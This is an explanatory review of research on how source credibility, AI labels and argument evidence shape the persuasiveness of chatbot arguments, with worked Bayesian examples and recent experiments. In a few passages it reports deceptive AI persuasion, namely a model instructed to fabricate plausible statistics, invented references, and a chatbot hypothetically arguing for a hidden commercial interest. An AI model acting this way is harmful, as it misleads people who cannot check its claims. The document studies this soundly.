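# How source credibility affects the persuasive power of AI-generated arguments

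## Persuasion by AI and what makes a source credible

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes the source of a message to be. Psychologists have studied its effect on persuasion since the mid-twentieth century, mostly using messages attributed to a named person or publication. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write arguments on almost any subject for individual users and for the companies, campaigns and governments that deploy them. Readers often know very little about where these arguments come from.

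Suppose a resident asks the chatbot on a local news site whether the city's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre is a good one. The chatbot argues in favour and politely answers two objections. It says a similar charge cut traffic by a fifth, and cites a study by author and year. The resident cannot see the chatbot's instructions, which might ask for balance or might come from the firm that hopes to sell the cameras. The study may not exist, since language models sometimes invent references. Fabrication can also be deliberate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on human audiences, describes a debate study in which researchers told a model to make up plausible statistics. The model shifted people's positions more often than ordinary human arguments did, but it also tailored its case to each opponent, so the invented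 figures may not explain the whole difference.

Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a given direction. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines it as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. The second definition suits chatbots better because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the change.

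Credibility has two parts: expertise, which is whether the source is in a position to know, and trustworthiness, which is whether it would honestly pass on what it knows. A source can easily have one without the other. The camera firm, for example, may understand road charging better than anyone else in the city and still not be honest about it. A credibility cue is any sign an audience uses to judge either part, such as a label, a citation or a record of past accuracy. Chatbots provide many cues through style alone. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) lists fluent language, a confident tone, quick responses and socially apt turn-taking among the features that people can read as expertise or goodwill.

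### The same article under different names

The classic test of source credibility attributes the same text to different sources. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles, on whether antihistamines should need a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

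When an article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0% of cases moved towards its position (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted name. Students learned the facts about equally well in both conditions, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz, so distrust made them less likely to accept the argument even though they had read it. Distrust also affected how they judged the writing. Among students who did not already share the article's position, half thought the facts justified the conclusion when the source was trusted, and 37% did when it was distrusted.

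Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared, with a net change of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called this a "sleeper effect" and attributed it to people remembering the argument but no longer spontaneously connecting it with *Pravda*. The rise for distrusted sources is less certain than the decline for trusted ones. Experiments of this design have usually reached statistical significance by comparing how the two groups changed, and much of that difference comes from the decline for trusted sources.

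The study was small, with 61 students in the main analysis, and its average covers large differences between articles. The source made a large difference for the submarine article (36% against zero), but for the cinema article the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral condition, as they pointed out, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. Experiments that compare an "AI" byline with a "human" one but omit an unsigned version have the same problem.

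Pornpitakpan's review *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) covered five decades of evidence and found that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, but that high credibility can be a liability, depending on the message, the channel, the audience and other factors. The advantage is also modest. A meta-analysis, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that the source accounted for an average of nine percent of explained variance among studies that reported significant findings. This probably overstates the effect, because it leaves out studies where the source made no detectable difference.

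### Weighing arguments and following cues

By the 1970s, studies had found that expert sources could increase persuasion, have no effect or reduce it. Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these mixed results. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the information relevant to an issue, which requires both motivation and ability. People who have both take the "central route", in which they examine the arguments, compare them with what they already know, and change their attitude if their thoughts are mostly favourable. People who lack either tend to take the "peripheral route" and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's credentials. If no cue is available, they keep their existing attitude. Most real cases fall on a continuum between these extremes. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitude changes made through the central route last longer,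 resist counter-argument better and guide behaviour more.

An experiment at the University of Missouri shows each of the two routes dominating under different conditions. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates a recording that urged the university to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They varied the timing of the change, the source of the proposal and the strength of the arguments. Half the students heard that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. Half believed that the proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard eight strong arguments, with data from other universities, and half heard eight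 weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and later got a good job. A separate group of 18 students gave their opinion without hearing the recording.

| What students believed about the proposal | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, from the commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, from the high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, from the commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
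| In ten years, from the high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| No recording | −0.18 | |

The numbers are attitudes towards the exam in standardised units, where higher means more favourable. When the exam was imminent, average attitudes were about 1.1 units higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, and about 0.1 higher when the source was the commission rather than the high-school class. When the exam was ten years off, the difference between strong and weak arguments fell to about 0.3 and the difference between the sources rose to 0.7.

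Petty and colleagues also asked the students to rate how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. Attributing the message to the commission instead of the high-school class raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students had inferred expertise from the arguments, and more readily than from the credentials. This less noticed result matters a good deal for chatbots. When an experiment finds that readers who trusted a message also agreed with it, they may have trusted it because they found its arguments convincing.

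A single feature can also work by either route. When a chatbot cites a study on congestion charging, the citation serves as an argument for a reader who opens the study and thinks about its method, but as a cue for a reader who only notices that there is a citation. The number of arguments can also work either way. Petty and colleagues raised this problem with an earlier experiment that had compared messages containing two and six arguments, since a listener who thinks about none of the arguments can still tell that six is more than two. They therefore kept the number at eight. The same problem arises with chatbots, which can produce dozens of arguments.

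### Measuring belief change

Most experiments on AI persuasion aim to measure belief change, the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after the message, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. This difference can mislead because people's answers vary a little when they rate the same claim twice, and the news may change their opinions in between. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to the persuasive message or to a control group that reads or discusses something unrelated. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the message, subtracting the control group's average change from the message group's gives an estimate of the message's effect.

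Take the congestion charge again, with invented ratings of the claim "The city should introduce the charge".

| Group | Before | After | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message signed by a university economist | 42 | 55 | +13 | +10 |
| Same message signed by the camera firm | 43 | 50 | +7 | +4 |
| Conversation about gardening (control) | 42 | 45 | +3 | 0 |

The message moved readers by 10 points under the economist's name and by 4 under the firm's, so using the economist's name added 6 points. Without the gardening group for comparison, a researcher would have estimated the effect of the firm's version at 7 points, almost double its real effect.

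Suppose that the questionnaire also asks how trustworthy the author seemed, and that readers can sign a petition for the charge at the end. Readers of the firm's version might rate its author 30 out of 100 for trustworthiness, still shift their view by 4 points, and then not sign the petition. Perceived credibility, belief change and reliance (acting on advice, as distinct from saying that one trusts the adviser) are different outcomes, so a study that measures one has not measured the others. Carrillo and colleagues likewise note that a chatbot user may find an argument compelling but keep their original position, or report being influenced but not act on it. They had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and collected separate ratings for the strength of people's convictions, their felt change of opinion, the chatbot's humanness and a hypothetical gift to charity.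 Convictions tended to persist across the four weeks. The question about opinion change asked participants how far the conversation had altered their views, which measures perceived change rather than the difference between ratings taken before and after.

### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The experiments compared AI systems, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first three experiments, participants discussed British policy questions and rated their attitudes before and afterwards, while a control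 group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Across the first two, AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters moved them by 6.0 points less than AI did, even though they had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes of £1,000. In the third experiment, professional fundraisers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than AI did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a fundraiser from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for that charity. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

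The researchers did not tell participants in these experiments whether their partner was a human or a machine. The AI won without an announced identity or credentials, which shows that a large effect is possible without them. The experiments do not show whether announcing an identity would have increased or reduced the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the volume of information it provides. When they limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained with a coaching tool. Across 13 conditions, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between averages, and the researchers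 acknowledge that several mechanisms could explain them. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about, or the length of the list might itself serve as a cue. Petty and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude that last possibility.

Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

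The effects had also faded when the researchers followed up with participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The participants were paid volunteers who talked with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. People scrolling past a chatbot's answer may give it far less attention, and none of the human persuaders had the standing with their audience that a friend or a family doctor has.

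### Three things called credibility

In everyday talk, people call a chatbot "credible" without distinguishing three properties. The first is the believed identity of the author, which Hovland and Weiss manipulated. The resident trusts the answer on the congestion charge because it seems to come from a newspaper, or distrusts it because it seems to come from a camera firm. This belief can be wrong, and a chatbot's operator can often shape it.

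Verifiability is a property of claims. A claim is verifiable if the audience could, with some effort, check it against evidence independent of the speaker. "A similar charge cut traffic by a fifth" is verifiable if the study exists and the resident can get hold of it, while "most sensible people support the charge" is barely verifiable. Verifiability matters even if few people check, provided the speaker has something to lose when someone does. But a claim can be easy to check, false and still persuasive, as the near-zero correlation in the conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues suggests.

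A track record is how often an adviser has been right in earlier exchanges with the same person. To learn it, the person needs to find out the correct answers from another source. A resident who asks the chatbot for bus times finds out at the bus stop whether it was right. Evidence on whether a congestion charge benefits the city may take years to arrive, if it ever does, and by then there will be other explanations for the traffic. Policy advice is therefore much harder to judge by experience than advice on buses, and a resident who has come to trust the chatbot on buses may also trust it on policy.

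Researchers disagree about what most persuades people who read an AI's argument. One view is that people respond to who they think is speaking, so the same words persuade more or less depending on their supposed author. Research on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, the tendencies to give advice less or more weight because it came from a machine, belongs to this view. A second view is that readers respond to the evidence in the argument, whoever supplies it. A third view is that credibility comes from claims that can be checked. This view draws on economists' models of cheap talk (claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check) and of disclosure games (in which a speaker cannot lie but can choose which facts to reveal).

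## The view that people respond to who they think is speaking

Readers can check very little of what a chatbot tells them while they are reading it. The resident who asks about the congestion charge has not measured traffic in other cities, so until they look up the study, they judge whether the chatbot is right mainly by what they believe about it. On the source view, those beliefs account for much of the chatbot's persuasive power.

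### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

The best causal evidence for this view comes from an experiment on warnings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held and that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' position while staying truthful. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen, and another read that AI models have biases, in no particular political direction, which companies try to correct. Two other groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. One of these also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, with a leading politician from that party.

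Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the warning with the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% in the first group and 22.1% in the second. The warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%.

These percentages may understate how much the warning reduced persuasion. Every group discussed the misconception with ChatGPT, so we don't know how much ratings would have changed after a chat about an unrelated topic. Some change is likely, because the researchers selected people who held the misconception, and people selected for a strong answer tend to give a milder one the second time. If 0.2 points of the 1.20-point change would have happened anyway, the warning removed about a third of the real effect.

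The warned participants wrote more and argued back more than the others, and the transcripts show little sign that they dismissed ChatGPT out of hand. Hovland and Weiss's students had likewise judged the same article less well justified when it was attributed to a source they distrusted. In both cases, the source seems to have changed how people judged the arguments, rather than just giving them a way to avoid thinking about them. The conversations with ChatGPT were live, so the extra pushback may also have changed what it wrote.

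Noticing bias for oneself may reduce its influence less than being told about it in advance. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. The biased models shifted opinions even among people with opposing politics, and recognising the bias did not reduce its influence. This seems to count against the source view, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who would recognise the bias. Some participants may also have recognised it only after the argument had persuaded them.

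### Why "AI" can sound better or worse than "human"

A warning about party bias gives people an obvious reason for distrust. The word "AI" is more ambiguous, and research on how people react to machines supports opposite predictions about its effect.

The optimistic prediction comes from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines perform better than humans or are more neutral. Waddell (2025) quotes the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar's version for news: if a machine chose the story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". The shortcut can also affect behaviour. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations, users revealed their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. A later paper with the same main title, *Machine heuristic* (2024), surveyed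 1,129 people and found that they describe machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid, superfluous and complex. An AI label could therefore make an argument about the congestion charge seem more neutral, or make its source seem unable to understand cities.

Research on advice gives the optimistic prediction some support. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The study measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses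 143 pounds and then 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

The difference was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

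The researchers may have been thinking of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five studies, and in the airline task the human forecasts had almost twice as much error. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

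Participants in this work who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, yet Logg and colleagues point out that others often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. The two results are consistent if people start with a good opinion of machines and lower it sharply when a machine errs. Users who have never caught a chatbot in a mistake would then give its arguments extra weight, and users who have found an invented reference would lower their opinion of it more than they would for a person who invented one.

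How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the human alternative. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary survey participants, a weak alternative, and its advantage shrank when people chose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments that other researchers had interpreted as showing that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human when both had performed equally well in the past, but preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

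Most of these experiments gave people an estimate or forecast with no supporting argument. People had little besides its source to judge it by, so the same labels may well matter less when they are attached to an argument.

### Why it makes sense to consider the source

A perfectly rational reader would also consider the source. Suppose the resident thinks the claim "a charge would cut traffic" is as likely to be true as false, a prior belief of 0.5. They also give a probability of *r* that the chatbot is an honest expert, which would assert the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Otherwise, the chatbot works for the camera firm, for example, and asserts the claim whether or not it is true.

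If the claim is true, the chance that the resident hears it is 0.9*r* + (1 − *r*). If it is false, the chance is 0.1*r* + (1 − *r*). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the assertion favours the claim:

likelihood ratio = (0.9*r* + 1 − *r*) / (0.1*r* + 1 − *r*)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A belief of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the new odds equal the ratio. At *r* = 0.9 the ratio is about 4.8 and belief rises to 0.83. At *r* = 0 the ratio is 1, and the resident learns nothing from the assertion because they would have heard it whether or not it was true.

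Suppose the chatbot also cites a study, and the resident opens it and sees that it reports a fall in traffic. If such a study would report a fall 80% of the time when charges work and 20% of the time when they don't, it has a likelihood ratio of 4. As long as the expert's opinion rests on other evidence, the study multiplies the odds by a further 4, regardless of who pointed it out.

| Chance that the speaker is an honest expert (*r*) | Belief after the claim alone | Belief after the claim and the checked study |
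|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Without the study, a highly trusted speaker leaves the resident 33 percentage points more confident than a worthless one does. With the study, the difference is 15 points. Checkable evidence therefore reduces the source's influence without removing it, but only if the resident checks it, because an unchecked citation is only as credible as the speaker.

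Even when a study is genuine, the resident needs to know who chose it. If the camera firm's chatbot had five such studies to choose from and would show any favourable one, it could find one 67% of the time even if charges didn't work. A genuine study from that chatbot should therefore raise the resident's belief that charges work only to about 0.60, instead of 0.80.

### Emails marked "Edited by ChatGPT"

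A richer version of this model adds the strength of the argument. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, tested such a version with office emails. They recruited 308 professionals in the UK, the US and Canada and analysed answers from 232. They excluded most of the others for leaving the survey unfinished or failing attention checks. They excluded eight because they had started out completely certain, and Bayes' rule cannot change a belief held with certainty.

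Participants read four exchanges in which one employee of a fictional London marketing agency asked another for advice. The exchanges covered every combination of a reliable or unreliable adviser and a strong argument (with statistics, for example) or a weak one (personal opinion). For half the participants, every email ended with the words "Edited by ChatGPT", although humans had written all of them. Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee asking for advice was to follow it.

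The model works out how probable the email is if the hypothesis *H* is true, by adding up four cases:

P(email | *H*) = sum of P(email | *H*, argument, sender) × P(argument) × P(sender)

Here "argument" is strong or weak and "sender" is reliable or unreliable. A corresponding sum gives the probability of the email if *H* is false, and Bayes' rule uses the two probabilities to update the belief in *H*. Karabelnicoff and Madsen took the inputs from a pilot study in which 70 people rated the senders and arguments.

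A reliable sender increased belief change by 20.9 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument increased it by 18.7 points compared with a weak one. The ChatGPT label reduced it by 7.2 points but did not detectably change how much weight people gave to the sender or the argument. Among people who saw the label, those with warmer attitudes to AI were more persuaded. The model's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in the final ratings, with or without the label. That figure measures how closely predictions and ratings rose and fell together, so it would be just as high if every prediction were ten points too high.

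These results partly support the source view, since the sender mattered at least as much as the argument. They fit less well with the idea that the label works by making people doubt the source. In the Bayesian model, doubt proportionally reduces the weight people give a speaker's word, so a label that created doubt should reduce a reliable sender's influence more than an unreliable sender's, which is small to begin with. The label reduced both by about the same amount. Perhaps people simply dislike the label, or the study was too small to detect the difference. Participants were also predicting what a fictional employee would do, which may not match what would have persuaded the participants themselves.

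### Health advice from a nurse and from AI

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,502 American adults rated the same health advice, attributed to a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice received an average credibility rating of 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Participants also rated the human nurse as more competent and more benevolent than either AI. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not improve its ratings overall.

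Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs. Ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, out of 4, differed by 0.28 between intuitive and counterintuitive advice, but by about 0.15 between the human nurse and an AI.

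Content and source are hard to separate, even though this result seems to favor content, because an implausible claim is itself evidence about the speaker. In the congestion charge model, a resident might start out 90% confident that the speaker is an honest expert. If the speaker then makes a claim that the resident had thought 90% likely to be true, that confidence falls only to 88%. If the resident had thought the claim only 10% likely, it falls to 62%. Even a reader who cares a great deal about the source will therefore give less weight to surprising advice.

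The results gave little support to the machine heuristic. The researchers had predicted that people would see less political bias in AI advice than in the nurse's, but they found no such difference. Most participants saw no bias from any source, which left little room for one. An exploratory analysis showed a pattern closer to the heuristic among medical sceptics, people who doubt doctors and trust their own judgement about their health. More sceptical participants tended to think the AI nurse was more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. The average effect of an AI label can therefore hide groups who react in opposite ways.

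The study measured judgements about fictional patients and did not record beliefs before and after the advice. It also excluded everyone who could not correctly name the source. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether the source matters to people who have noticed it, but probably overstates how much a label on a real website would matter.

### Warmth, personal references and trust

If credibility drives persuasion, features that make a chatbot seem friendlier or more familiar should make it more persuasive by raising trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and experts' recommendation to set money aside for its risks. They decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an AI assistant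 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered again.

The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In some conditions it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. In some it used contextualization, explaining each point through the user's own job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant's style | Average fall in confidence in the experts |
|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 |
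| Neutral, with personal references | 4.4 |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 |
| Warm, with personal references | 8.2 |

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either feature alone reduced its effect, but with both, the effect was not detectably different from the plain version's. Reliance hardly varied with style. Across the conditions, 57% of people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The study had no group that skipped the conversation or talked about something else, so the size of these shifts is less certain than the comparison between styles.

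What Yazan and colleagues call "competent trust" did predict persuasion. People who scored the assistant one point higher on a seven-point scale of this trust lost about 3.5 more points of confidence in the experts. The scale's questions were about whether the assistant was unbiased, was honest and had integrity, so it is closer to a measure of trustworthiness than of expertise. "Emotional trust", meaning comfort with relying on the assistant, predicted less persuasion once the analysis controlled for competent trust.

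But trust did not explain why the styles differed. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed it. The plain assistant scored about 0.3 points higher on competent trust than the others, but even if that gap were real, it would account for only about one of the roughly seven points separating the plain assistant from the versions with a single added feature. The researchers also measured trust after the decision, so participants may have trusted the assistant because it had convinced them, just as Petty and colleagues' students inferred expertise from strong arguments. Both the source view and its rivals predict a correlation between trust and persuasion.

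### What would count against the view

The experiment on bias warnings is strong evidence that the source makes some difference. The stronger claim, that the source accounts for most of the persuasion, is easier to test. Warned participants still moved 72% as far as unwarned ones, which suggests that something else was persuading them. However, the warning cast doubt on ChatGPT's honesty but not its expertise, and some participants may not have believed it. A harder test would be to convince people that the speaker is both ignorant and dishonest. If they still moved nearly as far as unwarned participants, the stronger claim would be wrong.

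The view would also be wrong if the same text changed readers' beliefs equally whoever they thought had written it, provided they had noticed and believed the attribution. Experiments that vary authorship labels come closest to testing this. Researchers need to measure credibility and belief change separately, because a label that lowers trust ratings without affecting belief change is evidence against the view. They also need to establish beforehand what readers think of AI. Otherwise, a positive effect can be explained as appreciation of AI and a negative one as aversion to it, and neither result could count against the view.

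The Bayesian version predicts more specifically that the source should matter most when readers can't check the claims. If a trusted name made a study that readers had opened and understood more persuasive by the same amount as a bare assertion, people would be relying on the name in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't justify. The view also implies that it should be harder for a chatbot to talk people out of a false belief if they distrust AI. It would be a serious problem for the view if chatbots were equally successful with people who trust AI and people who don't.

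An experiment could also compare a trusted chatbot's full case for or against the congestion charge with its one-sentence verdict alone. If the verdict changed people's views almost as much as the full case, most of the effect would come from the source, whereas if it barely changed them, most would come from the arguments.

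## The view that the evidence in the argument does the work

On the evidence view, AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them relevant facts and sound reasoning. The resident comes to support the congestion charge because the chatbot answers their objections well, and a neighbour who knew as much would be about as persuasive. Few neighbours know as much, but a chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject within seconds.

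This view comes mainly from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists think that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional or social needs, and that facts therefore do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too weak or too general. They asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and had GPT-4 Turbo rebut that evidence in a personalised conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later, whereas the advantage of trusted sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment had disappeared after four weeks.

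Pennycook told reporters that "evidence does matter", according to Semafor. In the same article, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that the researchers had confused the cure with the cause. Evidence might weaken a belief even if someone adopted it for psychological reasons. His objection concerns why people hold these beliefs, not why the conversations reduced them. The 2024 experiments could not settle that second question either. Participants may have deferred to the AI as an impartial expert, because they had read that it was neutral, or they may have responded to a patient and courteous conversation.

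### Removing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, to find out which features mattered. Participants again described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50. They then talked with the AI for three rounds and rated the statement again.

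The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. In the baseline version, the researchers instructed the model to talk people out of believing the theory by addressing their reasoning. Each of the other seven versions changed one thing.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10.9 | |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
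| The AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| The AI had to keep its replies short | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Participants learned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
| Participants learned that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| The rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
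| Participants rated the statement before giving their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |

The differences adjust for how strongly people believed the theory at the start, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the falls in belief. The interval is the range of differences that are plausible given the data. The last two versions test whether the result depends on how the researchers measured belief, and it does not seem to.

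Only the version without facts was clearly worse. Its instructions prohibited the AI from using counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but still required it to make clear its position that the theory was false. The AI averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead it used analogies and stories, and 91% of its first messages acknowledged the believer's feelings and asked them to think of the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. In this version, 5.7% of participants who started above 50 ended below 50, compared with 16.5% in the baseline version.

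This comes close to comparing a chatbot's full case with its verdict alone. Participants in both versions read the same introduction to the same AI and learned that it disagreed with them, but only one group heard its reasons. The verdict, even with emotional appeals added, produced about a third as much change as the full case, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 72%. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the effect as having "disappeared" without counterevidence, which is too strong.

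The other changes to the AI's instructions also support the evidence view. When the AI had to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport but rebutted people's claims about as thoroughly, and belief fell just as far. When it had to be brief, it used about half as many words (588 instead of 1,226 per conversation) and a third fewer factual claims, and it mostly cut the social and rhetorical material. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades by making more claims, which seems at odds with this result. But their limits on speed and length cut the number of claims by two thirds, and the first few good rebuttals may matter most.

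### What the experiment could have missed

The two versions that changed what participants knew about the AI matter most for the source view. An intent disclosure is a notice that the AI is trying to change the reader's mind. It gives people a reason to doubt the AI's honesty, yet belief still fell by 9.1 points. But the researchers added the notice to the standard introduction, which described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", as did the introduction to the debate version. Participants therefore read in the same paragraph that the AI had a goal and that it was impartial. A notice without that reassurance might have had a larger effect.

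The experiment was also too small to detect moderate differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the baseline fall. The strongest warning tested by DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, an effect this experiment would probably have missed. The two studies are therefore compatible. Costello and colleagues showed that several features are unnecessary for a large effect, and DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that distrust can make it smaller.

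Pooling the comparisons gives a more precise estimate, but only of the average effect. The six versions that kept the facts differed from the baseline by an average of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 3.3. It is unlikely that all six features contribute much, but a harmful change could still be cancelling out a helpful one.

### Cats, dogs and a single message

The first experiment had no control group, so part of the fall in belief may have occurred because people selected for a strong belief tend to report a weaker one when asked again. The second experiment, which had 903 participants and used the newer model GPT-5.2, measured this drift with a control group that talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

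| Second experiment | Average fall in belief | Share who moved from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation about the theory | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One message about the theory | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Drift therefore explains very little of the result. If drift was also 1.4 points in the first experiment, the real effects were about 9.5 points with facts and 2.4 without. On that rough estimate, the version without facts had a quarter of the effect of the version with them, instead of a third.

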